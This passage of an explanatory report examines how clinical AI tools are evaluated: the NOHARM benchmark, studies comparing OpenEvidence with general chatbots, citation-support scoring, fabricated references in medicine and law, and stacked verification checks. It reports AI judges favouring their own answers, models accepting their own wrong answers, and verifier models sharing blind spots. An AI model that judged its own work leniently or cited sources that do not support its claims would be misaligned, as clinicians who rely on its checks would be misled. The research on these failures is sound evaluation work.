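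UpToDate's criticism about reproducibility is fair, because the team released its scoring guide and some sample queries but not the full set. OpenEvidence's objection to the public tests is also fair, but it doesn't apply to the 100 real queries. The alleged conflict of interest, if real, could have influenced which questions the researchers chose or how they set up the products, but it could not have revealed to the 12 physicians which answers came from OpenEvidence.

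### How NOHARM builds and scores a case

The clinical tools did better on NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues. It is based on electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. Three physicians sampled a collection of 4,356 such exchanges at Stanford and picked 149 candidates. They changed details to hide the patients' identities, and specialists then had to approve both the case and its recommendations. This left 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. For each case, the specialists also chose ten variations that should not change the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, bringing the total to 1,100 tasks.

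The team next asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations for each case. Merging duplicates reduced the 17,278 responses to 4,249 possible actions a doctor might take. Three physicians rated every action on the nine-point scale described earlier. One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immune therapy. She wants to continue, and her next dose is due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 advised holding the dose, speaking to her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction.

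Each system writes its advice as free text. One Gemini model picks out the recommended actions and matches them to the list, and another reviews the matches. The score is a weighted version of the precision and recall used for the NICE rules. If $M$ is the set of listed actions that the answer recommends, $A$ is the set the physicians judged appropriate and $w_i$ is the weight of action $i$, then

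$$P = \frac{\sum_{i \in M \cap A} w_i}{\sum_{i \in M} w_i}, \qquad R = \frac{\sum_{i \in M \cap A} w_i}{\sum_{i \in A} w_i}.$$

The weight is 1 where an error could cause mild harm, 8 for moderate harm and 24 for severe harm. An action gets half credit if the answer covers it only partly, such as by giving the right drug with the wrong duration. Precision falls when an answer recommends something harmful, and recall falls when it leaves something out. Suppose a case has one appropriate action with a weight of 24, two with a weight of 8 and four with a weight of 1, for a total of 44. An answer that includes only the most important action has a recall of 24/44, or 55%, which is higher than the 20/44, or 45%, for an answer that includes everything else.

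Wu and colleagues chose these weights because small adjustments barely changed the ranking of systems. Nobody has shown that a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one, so the share of cases with potential for severe harm is easier to interpret than the combined score.

### What NOHARM found

The main analysis covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Depending on the system, following its advice exactly could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have led to severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was safer than no action. Most of the severe errors were omissions.

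The four clinical tools had the lowest rates of severe error, with no significant differences among them. As a group, they also had better combined scores than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the best openly available model. This was true whether the systems received only the case or were also told to give a complete answer in 200 or 500 words. Every system did worse when irrelevant details of a case changed, but the clinical tools declined less than the general models.

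These percentages are not rates of injury. The grader was strict and often counted an action as omitted if the answer implied it without stating it. Many of the missing actions were counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. The cases were also fairly unusual, puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist but seldom urgent. The comparison between systems is more reliable than the absolute rates because the same grader scored them all.

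### A later study in favour of OpenEvidence

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, preprint, June 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in a single week and 187 from HealthBench. The study involved 149 physicians. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw answers from two of the four systems, identically formatted and with names removed, and said which was better on each of five criteria.

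The main measure was the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. On accuracy, the scores were +24.7 points for OpenEvidence, −1.5 for Claude, −2.1 for Gemini and −21.1 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence's lead was largest on source quality, at +38.8. It also led on the HealthBench questions, though by less (+14.1 on accuracy), and among physicians who had no OpenEvidence account.

OpenEvidence supplied the questions, wrote to the physicians and ran the survey, and Spichak reports that it also paid the physicians for taking part. The researchers, who have no affiliation with the company, agreed the plan for collecting the data, fixed the analysis in advance and carried it out without knowing which system was which. They have published the questions, answers and ratings, which makes this study easier to check than the one in *Nature Medicine*.

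Of the 12,000 physicians the company contacted, 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. OpenEvidence users were more likely to complete it than non-users (1.6% against 1.0%). The typical physician spent about two minutes on each comparison, which is enough time to notice that an answer is thorough but perhaps not enough to look up a doubtful dose. None of the five questions covered whether an answer could harm the patient.

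### Why the studies disagree

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench, 100 real queries | 100 specialist consultations and 1,000 variants | 620 real queries, 187 from HealthBench |
| Source of the real cases | A corporate version of ChatGPT | Stanford consultations | OpenEvidence |
| Graders | Three AI models; 12 physicians for the real queries | An AI grader using physicians' ratings of each action | 149 physicians |
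| Ahead | General models | Four clinical tools | OpenEvidence |

General models won on questions that doctors had put to ChatGPT, and OpenEvidence won on questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence. Feng and colleagues suggest that doctors use the two products for different purposes and phrase their questions accordingly. That may well explain part of the difference. But the winners also differed on HealthBench, which both studies used, even though both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, so something besides the source of the questions must have changed the outcome.

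The choice of graders is an obvious possible explanation. Feng and colleagues had the three general models judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and its ranking of the systems had a slight negative correlation with the physicians' (−0.20). A panel of AI judges could therefore have favoured general models on the public tests in the *Nature Medicine* study. Such bias cannot explain the results on the real queries, which physicians graded. It also doesn't explain why the clinical tools won in NOHARM, where general models proposed the list of actions and did the grading. The NOHARM grader also had less room for favouritism, because it only matched actions to a list that physicians had already rated. Its matches agreed with physicians' about as well as the physicians agreed with one another.

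Contamination, where a model has seen a test's answers in training, is a similarly limited explanation. It could have inflated the general models' scores on MedQA and HealthBench, but not on unpublished queries. For NOHARM, Wu and colleagues kept 70% of the cases private. They also made two models memorise the public cases to see how contamination would affect the scores. Both models then scored nearly perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, and none of the systems in the comparison showed that pattern.

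Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the *Nature Medicine* study, told Spichak that general models had an advantage because they are more fluent and conversational. Her explanation fits the direction of the disagreement, since clarity was one of the four qualities the 12 physicians rated, whereas NOHARM gives no credit for style. But the physicians in Feng's study also judged whole answers, and they preferred OpenEvidence. Length seems to have swayed them. Every system had a positive margin on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two, and GPT-5.5, which came last, wrote the shorter answer 83% of the time, so the physicians may partly have been rating thoroughness when they rated accuracy.

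Thoroughness also matters a great deal in NOHARM, which requires a full plan and penalises every gap, though it doesn't help on an exam question with one correct option. Clinical tools probably have built-in instructions to cover tests, treatment and follow-up. When Wu and colleagues told all the systems to be complete, the general models improved and the clinical tools got slightly worse, as one would expect if the tools already had such instructions. These instructions explain only some of the clinical tools' lead, since the tools stayed ahead under every prompt.

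The hardest explanation to rule out is that the studies tested different products. The *Nature Medicine* study had two clinical tools and NOHARM had four, and these products change often, sometimes without a new version number. The researchers may also have reached the products in different ways. NOHARM's main results came from direct software connections, which needed the companies' permission. When the team typed cases in by hand, scores were lower wherever it could compare the two methods, although the testing dates also differed. OpenEvidence says it refused the NYU researchers such a connection, so they presumably used its public website. If so, their results may be closer to what a doctor sees on the screen, and NOHARM's to what the software can do.

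The scoring of completeness and the differences between products look like the main causes, with AI judges and contamination adding to the general models' lead on the public tests. This is a judgment, because the 100 real queries are not available to run through NOHARM's grader. Adam Rodman, a senior author of NOHARM, doesn't choose tools quite as its results would suggest. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. NOHARM's cases are much closer to the tricky kind, and the clinical tools did better on them.

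### A comparison that would isolate grounding

None of these three studies isolates the effect of grounding. A clinical tool differs from a general chatbot in its underlying model, instructions, sources, search and any checks that run before the answer appears. NOHARM's result could come from any of these differences. In Feng's study, all three general models could search the web, so every system had some form of retrieval and the study compared different ways of doing it.

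NOHARM and the *Nature Medicine* study also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and the strongest public models of December 2026, which include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. The trend in the Yale-led study suggests that retrieving established knowledge would help these newer models even less than it helped GPT-5.4, but it gives no reason to expect them to know about a drug warning from last month.

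Kim, Sohn and colleagues recommend comparing each system with the same model without retrieval, keeping other settings identical, and repeating the test whenever the model, the search, the collection or the intended use changes. For clinical tools, that would mean running one model on the same private cases alone, with an open web search, and with a curated source. Each version would need to run with and without the clinical tool's own instructions, since otherwise improvements due to the prompt could be credited to the evidence. Some cases should depend on guidance that changed after the model's training, because retrieval has the most to offer there. Graders should count severe omissions, severe commissions and refusals separately. Only the companies can switch off retrieval in existing products, so they would have to run the test or let someone else do it.

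Such a test would need far more cases than NOHARM has. Its 1,100 tasks come from only 100 cases, and a system that fails one task tends to fail others from the same case. With the correlations that Wu and colleagues report (0.5 to 0.85), the standard correction reduces the 1,100 tasks to the equivalent of about 115 to 185 independent ones. The safest system had potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases. Showing reliably that grounding cuts the rate from 3% to 1.5% would take roughly 1,500 independent cases for each version of the system if the versions answered different cases, and fewer if they all answered the same ones.

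## Whether a citation shows that an answer is right

Physicians preferred OpenEvidence's sources to those of the general models. Its references seem to be real, although Lotan and colleagues found attribution errors in three abstracts. A real reference may still not support the answer that cites it, and checking whether it does takes much longer than checking that it exists.

### How to score citation support

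The usual method is to split an answer into statements, open every source the answer cites, and judge whether the source supports the statement it accompanies. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *MedCite*, use a judge that gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Write $J(s,c)$ for the verdict on statement $s$ and source $c$, and $C_s$ for all the sources cited for $s$, read together. For an answer with $n$ statements and $m$ citations,

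$$\text{citation recall} = \frac{\#\{s : J(s, C_s) = 1\}}{n}, \qquad \text{citation precision} = \frac{\#\{(s,c) : J(s,c) > 0\}}{m}.$$

Recall is the share of statements that their sources fully support. Precision is the share of citations that support at least part of their statement. Here is how a reply about ostravacin, the invented antibiotic, might score:

| Statement | Passages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
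|---|---|---|---|
| The adult dose is 500 mg twice a day | Adult dosing | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| If clearance is below 30, give 250 mg twice a day and test potassium on day three | Kidney dosing; monitoring | Yes, by the two together | 2 of 2 |
| Patients over 75 need half the dose | Adult dosing | No | 0 of 1 |
| Nausea is rare | None | No | None cited |

Two of the four statements have full support, so recall is 50%. Three of the four citations help support a statement, so precision is 75%. If the reply had contained only the first statement, both scores would be 100%, but the woman with failing kidneys would get twice the dose she should. Neither score drops because an answer leaves something out or doesn't suit the patient.

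The scores also depend on rules that differ between studies. SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline from Stanford, counts a statement as supported if any source in the response supports it. Under this rule, the second statement above would fail because no single passage covers both the dose and the potassium test, while the third would pass if another source in the response supported it.

The judge that Zhang and colleagues used for quotations is stricter. It may use the doctor's question to learn who the patient is, but not as evidence. In a close call it gives the claim less credit, and it marks the whole claim as contradicted if the quotation contradicts any part of it. MedCite's judge scores both contradicting and irrelevant sources 0. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test on pancreatic cancer, measures the share of links that directly support the model's claims, which is close to precision. It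 also records whether the model searched at all, using 40 questions that called for references.

Physicians' time is expensive, so a model usually does the judging. The evidence on how well models do this is mixed. In the SourceCheckup study, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of physicians more often than physicians agreed with one another. Wang and colleagues found much weaker agreement, which they measured with kappa. GPT-4o scored about 0.41 against medical experts, and the best models scored 0.62 for recall and 0.54 for precision, compared with 0.83 and 0.66 among the experts themselves. Two small models built for medical text scored lowest.

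Judging whether a medical source supports a statement is difficult partly because the reader often has to supply a step in the reasoning. For example, to accept a paper as evidence that cardiac injury is common in critical COVID-19, the judge may have to know that a raised blood level of the protein troponin is a sign of cardiac injury.

### What the measurements have found

The SourceCheckup study put 1,200 medical questions to five models and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The most advanced of the five was GPT-4 with web search. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) reports that up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it gave, and that nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. The other four did worse, and Gemini Pro, then Google's newest model, fully supported as few as 10% of its responses. Those four also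 invented many web addresses, a problem that disappeared with web search.

The two figures for GPT-4 suggest that unsupported statements were concentrated in certain responses. If 30% of statements lacked support and were scattered at random, a response with five statements would be fully supported only about 17% of the time. More than half of the responses were fully supported, so the others must have contained many unsupported statements. GPT-4 did best on questions based on Mayo Clinic pages and UpToDate articles, while only 30% of its answers were fully supported on questions based on a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice.

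These models are now several generations old. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports that a later version of the study, from 2025, covered seven models and found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported. Newer models still fall short, as Claude Opus 5 did with its quotations in the study by Zhang and colleagues.

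In a medRxiv preprint summarised by Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues examined 270 review articles on heart disease written by three AI models with web search. They compared all 8,050 references with PubMed, the main index of medical research, and found problems in 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% of those from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% of those from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Fabrications made up 0.6% of the problems. In 77% of the problems, the reference carried a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article.

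Yesil Science describes this as real papers cited for claims they don't contain, which seems to go further than the figures support. A model can name a suitable paper but get its number wrong, which inconveniences the reader but isn't the same as misreporting the paper. A reference can also have the right number and still not support the sentence it follows. Yesil Science also concludes that popular topics are as prone to errors as obscure ones, because the difference between topics was not statistically significant. But the P value was 0.052, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so a real difference remains quite possible.

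Shin and colleagues also tested an automated check on 270 references that experts had already judged. It flagged 60 of the 62 bad ones and wrongly flagged about three of the other 208. This is far better than the system of Vladika and colleagues, which flagged about half of the wrong claims in answers to new questions. But the tasks are very different, since judging whether advice about cancer treatment is correct takes more than looking up which article a number belongs to.

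### Accuracy can rise while support falls

A system can retrieve passages first and cite them as it writes, or it can write the answer without sources and then search for passages that match each statement. Wang and colleagues compared these methods, and a combination of them, on sets of research questions with known answers. The results below are for GPT-4o on one of those sets, PubMedQA.

| Method | Answers correct | Citation recall | Citation precision |
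|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve, then write and cite | 75.6% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Write from memory, then search for support | 50.6% | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Retrieve, write and cite, then search again | 75.6% | 84.5% | 89.4% |

When GPT-4o wrote from memory, it got only about half of the questions right, yet its citations scored much better than those in the more accurate answers above. The model gave a verdict and several sentences of explanation, and the citation scores covered the explanation, which can be factually sound even when the verdict is wrong. The search also covered 24.6 million documents, which probably raised the scores because a collection that large contains support for most plausible sentences.

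The combined method did best on both the correctness of its answers and the support for its statements, so improving one need not worsen the other. However, nearly a quarter of its answers were wrong, even though about 85% of its statements were fully supported.

The same pattern appeared when the team added retrieval to a small model, Llama 3 8B, and used the same method to attach citations afterwards with and without retrieval. On a second set of questions, retrieval raised accuracy from 71% to 83%, but citation recall fell from 59% to 49% and citation precision from 53% to 43%. A hospital that chose between the two versions by their citation scores would pick the less accurate one. Wang and colleagues recommend assessing an answer's citations only if the answer is correct.

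A citation may not even show where a statement came from. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* describes work by Van Dort and Heuss (2026), who looked inside a model that answers from retrieved passages. They found that the model may cite a passage whether or not it took the statement from there. The model can draw a dose from memory and then cite a nearby passage for it. If the passage gives the same dose, no harm follows, but the reader cannot tell whether the model used the passage.

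### Real sources beside wrong answers

Jessica Bergsbaken, who teaches pharmacy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and four colleagues looked for such faults in OpenEvidence's advice about medicines. They reviewed the existing research on the product and asked it specific questions about drug treatment. According to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note from Wisconsin's health librarians, they also examined how accurately it summarises its sources, which earlier research had largely overlooked.

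UW–Madison researchers found mistakes in a popular AI clinical tool's dosing recommendations for a heart medication. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) calls the drug dose "dangerously high". These cases show that a widely used product makes such errors, but not how often.

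The error in the miscarriage answer is harder to catch by checking references than a wrong dose, which a checker can look up in a drug reference. The research can be genuine, and a faithful summary of it would score perfectly for citation support. The problem is that the research doesn't fit the question, so a checker has to read the question as closely as the paper.

SourceCheckup found other ways an answer can cite a real source that doesn't support it. GPT-4 wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally well to all groups of people, and cited a paper that had concluded the opposite. GPT-4 also recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, a machine that sends current through the patient's chest in one direction. The source discussed only biphasic machines, which send current both ways and use less energy. But American resuscitation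 guidelines have long advised 360 joules for monophasic machines, so the statement was probably right even though its source didn't support it. Finding that 30% of statements are unsupported therefore doesn't mean that 30% are wrong.

Near misses of this kind arise partly from how the search works. In one of MedCite's examples, a model wrote about chlorotoxin, and a search by meaning returned a document about calitoxin. Both are toxins, but the document doesn't support the claim. Searching by exact words was better at finding support, with a citation recall of 78%, compared with 66% for searching by meaning. The best results came from searching by words first and then ranking the results by meaning. A system that retrieves by meaning alone may therefore be poor at finding sources to cite, even if it finds useful material for writing the answer.

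Grading the type of source does not solve the problem either. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) rates how well each type of source suits a field. For medical questions, government health agencies and peer-reviewed research get 5 out of 5, and wikis and forums get 1. This rating would rightly count against an answer based on forum posts. But it would presumably give a 5 to the research cited in the miscarriage answer, because the rating depends on who published the source, regardless of whom the research studied.

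The people best trained to look for these faults may not be able to use OpenEvidence. It requires the identification number that the United States issues to health professionals. Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian quoted in UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence*, says that without this number she cannot assess the product's sources or search precision, or help clinicians find the full text of the sources it cites.

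### When the source has invented references

Checking that a paper supports a statement doesn't check the paper's own references. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* reports that a Columbia University team searched four large databases for the titles of 97.1 million references in biomedical papers. The team found no match for 4,046 titles, in 2,810 papers, and counted them as fabricated.

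That is about one reference in 24,000, so fabricated references are still rare in the literature as a whole, but the trend is worrying. Throughout 2023 there were about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers. The rate began to climb in mid-2024 and reached 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, or roughly one for every 175 papers. The team suspects language models are responsible, and the timing fits, because papers usually take several months to appear after submission.

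The fabrications are also concentrated in certain papers, one of which had 18 fake references out of 30. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, says in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 Peer-Reviewed Medical Papers Have Fake Citations* that other papers already cite some of the fake references, which have also appeared in systematic reviews that inform care. A clinical tool that cites such a review gives the doctor a real, peer-reviewed reference, and the tool's statement may match the review word for word. An expert writing a guideline could catch the problem by tracing the evidence back, but Topaz thinks guideline developers currently have no way of knowing about it.

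### What law adds

Invented citations became a public problem for lawyers early on. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases in which courts have dealt with material invented by AI. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 cases from around the world, many involving people who represented themselves.

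Legal publishers offered grounded tools as the remedy. These tools search statutes and court decisions and write answers that link to them. LexisNexis advertised its linked citations as free of hallucination. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such tools in *Hallucination-Free?*, another Stanford study, which shares an author, Daniel Ho, with SourceCheckup. In 2024 they put more than 200 legal questions to the tools and to GPT-4 without a legal database. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it.

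By that measure, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated in about 17% of their answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, also from Thomson Reuters, did so in 33%, and GPT-4 in 43%. Grounding helped, but it left far more errors than the advertising implied. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate, but more than 60% of its answers were incomplete. Some of the questions contained false premises meant to mislead the tools, so lawyers may see fewer errors in ordinary work. All four systems have since changed.

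An answer can be wrong even when its citation links to a real source that supports it. In one of the errors, Lexis+ AI answered a question about the legal standard for abortion restrictions with the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and did set out that test in 1992, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

A newer comparison suggests that general models have since caught up with legal tools on accuracy, but not entirely on citing sources. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published results for three legal research tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the legal tools, at around 80%, but scored lower for citing proper authority (70%, against an average of 76%). The comparison did not include LexisNexis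 or Thomson Reuters.

Such errors are easier to catch in law than in medicine, for two reasons. First, anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute whether a case exists, and an indexing service called a citator lists later decisions that have overruled or limited it. A citator would have revealed the *Casey* error. Second, someone usually has a reason to check. The opposing lawyer gains by exposing an invented case, and the judge may check as well. These checks are largely why there are cases for Charlotin to count.

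*Verified Misguidance* rates official legal texts as authoritative by definition, with some justification. A statute in force is the law, whereas a medical trial is evidence about the people who took part in it. The difference is one of degree, because lawyers still have to argue over whether a precedent fits their client's facts. But they can argue before a judge, with the facts on record and an opponent to point out what is missing. A doctor can confirm in seconds that the ostravacin guideline recommends 250 mg, but no citator checks whether that recommendation fits this woman, and no opponent is looking for the heart drug.

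## Whether several checks catch more than one

Builders of medical systems add checks, such as a second model that reviews the first one's draft, because there is no opposing lawyer or judge to catch mistakes. How much these checks help depends on how good each one is and whether they miss the same errors.

### The arithmetic of layers

If 2% of the claims in a system's answers are wrong, each answer makes seven claims, and the errors fall at random, then $1 - 0.98^7$ or 13.2% of answers contain at least one error. A check with a sensitivity of 44%, slightly below what Vladika and colleagues measured on new questions, would miss 56% of the wrong claims. If the system corrected everything the check flagged, 1.12% of all claims would still be wrong and 7.6% of answers would still contain an error.

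When several checks miss errors independently, their miss rates multiply. If $e$ is the original error rate, $m_1, \dots, m_k$ are the miss rates and $n$ is the number of claims per answer, then

$$\text{answers with an error} = 1 - (1 - e\, m_1 m_2 \cdots m_k)^n.$$

If the checks tend to miss the same errors, the product is too optimistic. For two checks, the chance that both miss a given error is

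$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho \sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent, and 1 when two equally good checks always miss the same errors.

| Checks, each with 44% sensitivity | Wrong claims left | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 13.2% |
| One | 1.12% | 7.6% |
| Two, independent | 0.63% | 4.3% |
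| Two, correlation 0.5 | 0.87% | 6.0% |

For two equally good checks, a correlation of 0.5 halves the number of extra errors that the second one catches. Bringing the share of answers with an error below 1% would take five independent checks of this quality. Improving one check can also help as much as adding another, since a single check with a sensitivity of 70% would leave errors in 4.1% of answers, slightly fewer than the two independent checks would. Real errors probably cluster in the harder answers, so fewer answers would be affected than the table shows, but the comparison between one check and two would look much the same.

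The evidence on $\rho$ is mostly indirect. It comes from models that check themselves, comparisons of different models' mistakes, and teams of models.

### When a model checks itself

The simplest second check is to ask the model that wrote an answer whether it is right. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with six small open models on five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, then judged its own answer in a new session with the image available. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Across all answers, 48.5% of the verdicts were mistaken, about the same as tossing a coin.

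Some of this is general leniency. To separate that from a bias towards their own answers, Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six models, with the authorship hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how easily each model's errors passed, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it. Hiding the first answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help much either. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time.

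A narrower question worked better. In MirageCheck, the model generates a rival answer and works out which visible feature would distinguish the two. It then looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and keeps the original only if the observation supports it. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 39.5%. But judging from the published averages, the share of correct answers rejected rose from about 16% to 38%, so much of the improvement came from the check becoming stricter. Its average accuracy, with right and wrong answers weighted equally, rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%. Larger models may well do better.

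Another common method is to ask the same model several times and trust the answer if it doesn't change. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3-8B, a small model. On MedQA, the set of exam questions, all eight agreed immediately on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A vote can't flag these errors because all eight answers agree.

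Wang, Wang and Yang therefore had the system search for evidence against each unanimous answer and then ask again. This changed 14% to 27% of the wrong answers and 3% to 6% of the correct ones. That difference is large enough to help a system decide when to abstain, though most of the wrong answers did not change.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model should help if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on general multiple-choice questions. In one collection, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both erred picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A judge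 model that makes the same mistake as the model that wrote the answer will mark the wrong answer as right. The judges in the study consistently overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Newer results from law and medicine are similar. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which pooled 3,076 medical questions, a vote of twelve models scored 88.0%, compared with 88.3% for the best one. Even the best committee picked with hindsight scored only 89.4%. Weak models can outvote a strong one, so these results are stronger evidence against voting than against review.

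Two studies measure the correlation between models' errors, but neither figure can be used directly in the formula. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Forecasting errors vary in size, whereas a check either catches an error or misses it. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) is more relevant, and reports an average correlation of 0.55 among twelve models on medical exam questions. That figure is for the models' underlying tendency to err rather than the misses themselves, and for miss rates near one half it converts to a $\rho$ of about 0.37. In the example above, two checks with that correlation would leave 5.5% of answers with an error. This assumes that models share blind spots as much when they check answers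 as when they write them, which is plausible but untested here.

Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups selected for diversity with equally capable groups, and the diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten tests. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam-style test, they gave 9.0 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 9.9. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, but the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered on that test. That may be a good trade for a clinical system if someone else answers those questions.

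### Checks that read different evidence

Checks can also differ in which texts they use. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) studied statements such as "cardiomegaly is absent" (the heart is not enlarged). Such a statement has to agree with the patient's radiology report, and the reference text it cites has to support it. A verifier that doesn't use the report will give the same verdict whether the patient's heart is normal or enlarged.

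General language models with no special training mostly checked statements against the report, and on average accepted 83.0% of those that agreed with the report but weren't supported by their citation. Verifiers whose training included no statements that contradicted a report had the opposite weakness, and accepted 83.0% of such statements. They still passed the standard tests, which remove or replace the citation but never change the report. A hospital therefore can't tell from a good score on such a test whether the verifier takes the patient into account.

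Training on both kinds of error brought these figures down to 16.9% for unsupported citations and 23.9% for contradicted reports. But it also made the verifiers reject many valid statements when the citations came from articles they had not seen in training. Depending on the verifier, they accepted only 18% to 73% of the statements that agreed with the report and were supported by their citations.

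Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' results suggest that one verifier for the report and another for the citation would miss quite different errors, though they did not test verifiers in pairs. In the ostravacin example, checking the woman's drug list would add more than comparing the dose with the guideline a second time.

### Teams of models

Wu and colleagues tested teams of leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the NOHARM consultations. They tried three arrangements: a model revising its own advice, a chain in which one model revises another's, and a panel in which several models answer separately and one combines their answers. Each later model received all the earlier models' inputs and outputs.

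Teams didn't always beat the best model working alone. The gains depended on having a strong model as the final reviewer, and a badly ordered team could do worse than its best member. With the final reviewer and team size held constant, reviewing a different model's advice scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review. Wu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models from different developers make partly uncorrelated errors. The choice of final reviewer still mattered more than the mix of models. These gains are in the combined score, so they don't translate directly into a smaller share of cases with potential for severe harm.

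*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2026) does report harm rates. The study tested three "councils" of four models each on 100 invented eye cases written by specialists. Each model first answered separately, giving a diagnosis, four alternatives and five next steps. Each then reviewed and ranked all four answers without being told which model had written each one. One of the four then acted as chair and wrote a single answer from the drafts and reviews. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in any council, compared every answer with the specialists' diagnosis and plan.

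| Council | Correct diagnosis: members' average | Council | Potential harm: members' average | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading commercial models | 90.8% | 95.0% | 22.5% | 10.0% |
| Fast commercial models | 86.5% | 96.0% | 31.8% | 16.0% |
| Open models | 83.2% | 91.0% | 38.5% | 22.0% |

These are large improvements, and a second judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, also rated the councils better on both measures. But the comparison is with the average member, and a hospital could use the best one instead. GPT-5.2, a member of the council of fast models, gave potentially harmful answers in about 9% of cases on its own, against 16% for the council. Its management plans were also more complete. Misaghi and colleagues suggest that weaker members can dilute a strong model's answer, which fits the finding in NOHARM that the final reviewer matters most.

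The councils were better at removing bad advice than at filling gaps. Worked out as a share of all answers, harm from omission alone fell from about 14% with single models to 10% with councils, while harm that involved an error of commission fell from about 17% to 6%. Omission alone therefore accounted for more of the councils' harmful answers, at 60.4% compared with 44.5% for single models. Omissions may have fallen less because a chair looking for consensus drops a useful step that only one member proposed.

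### Finding what an answer leaves out

Checks that go through an answer's claims one by one cannot detect the missing potassium test in the ostravacin example. Each of these checks has a miss rate of 1 for this error in the formula, so adding ten more does not help. Most severe errors in NOHARM were also omissions.

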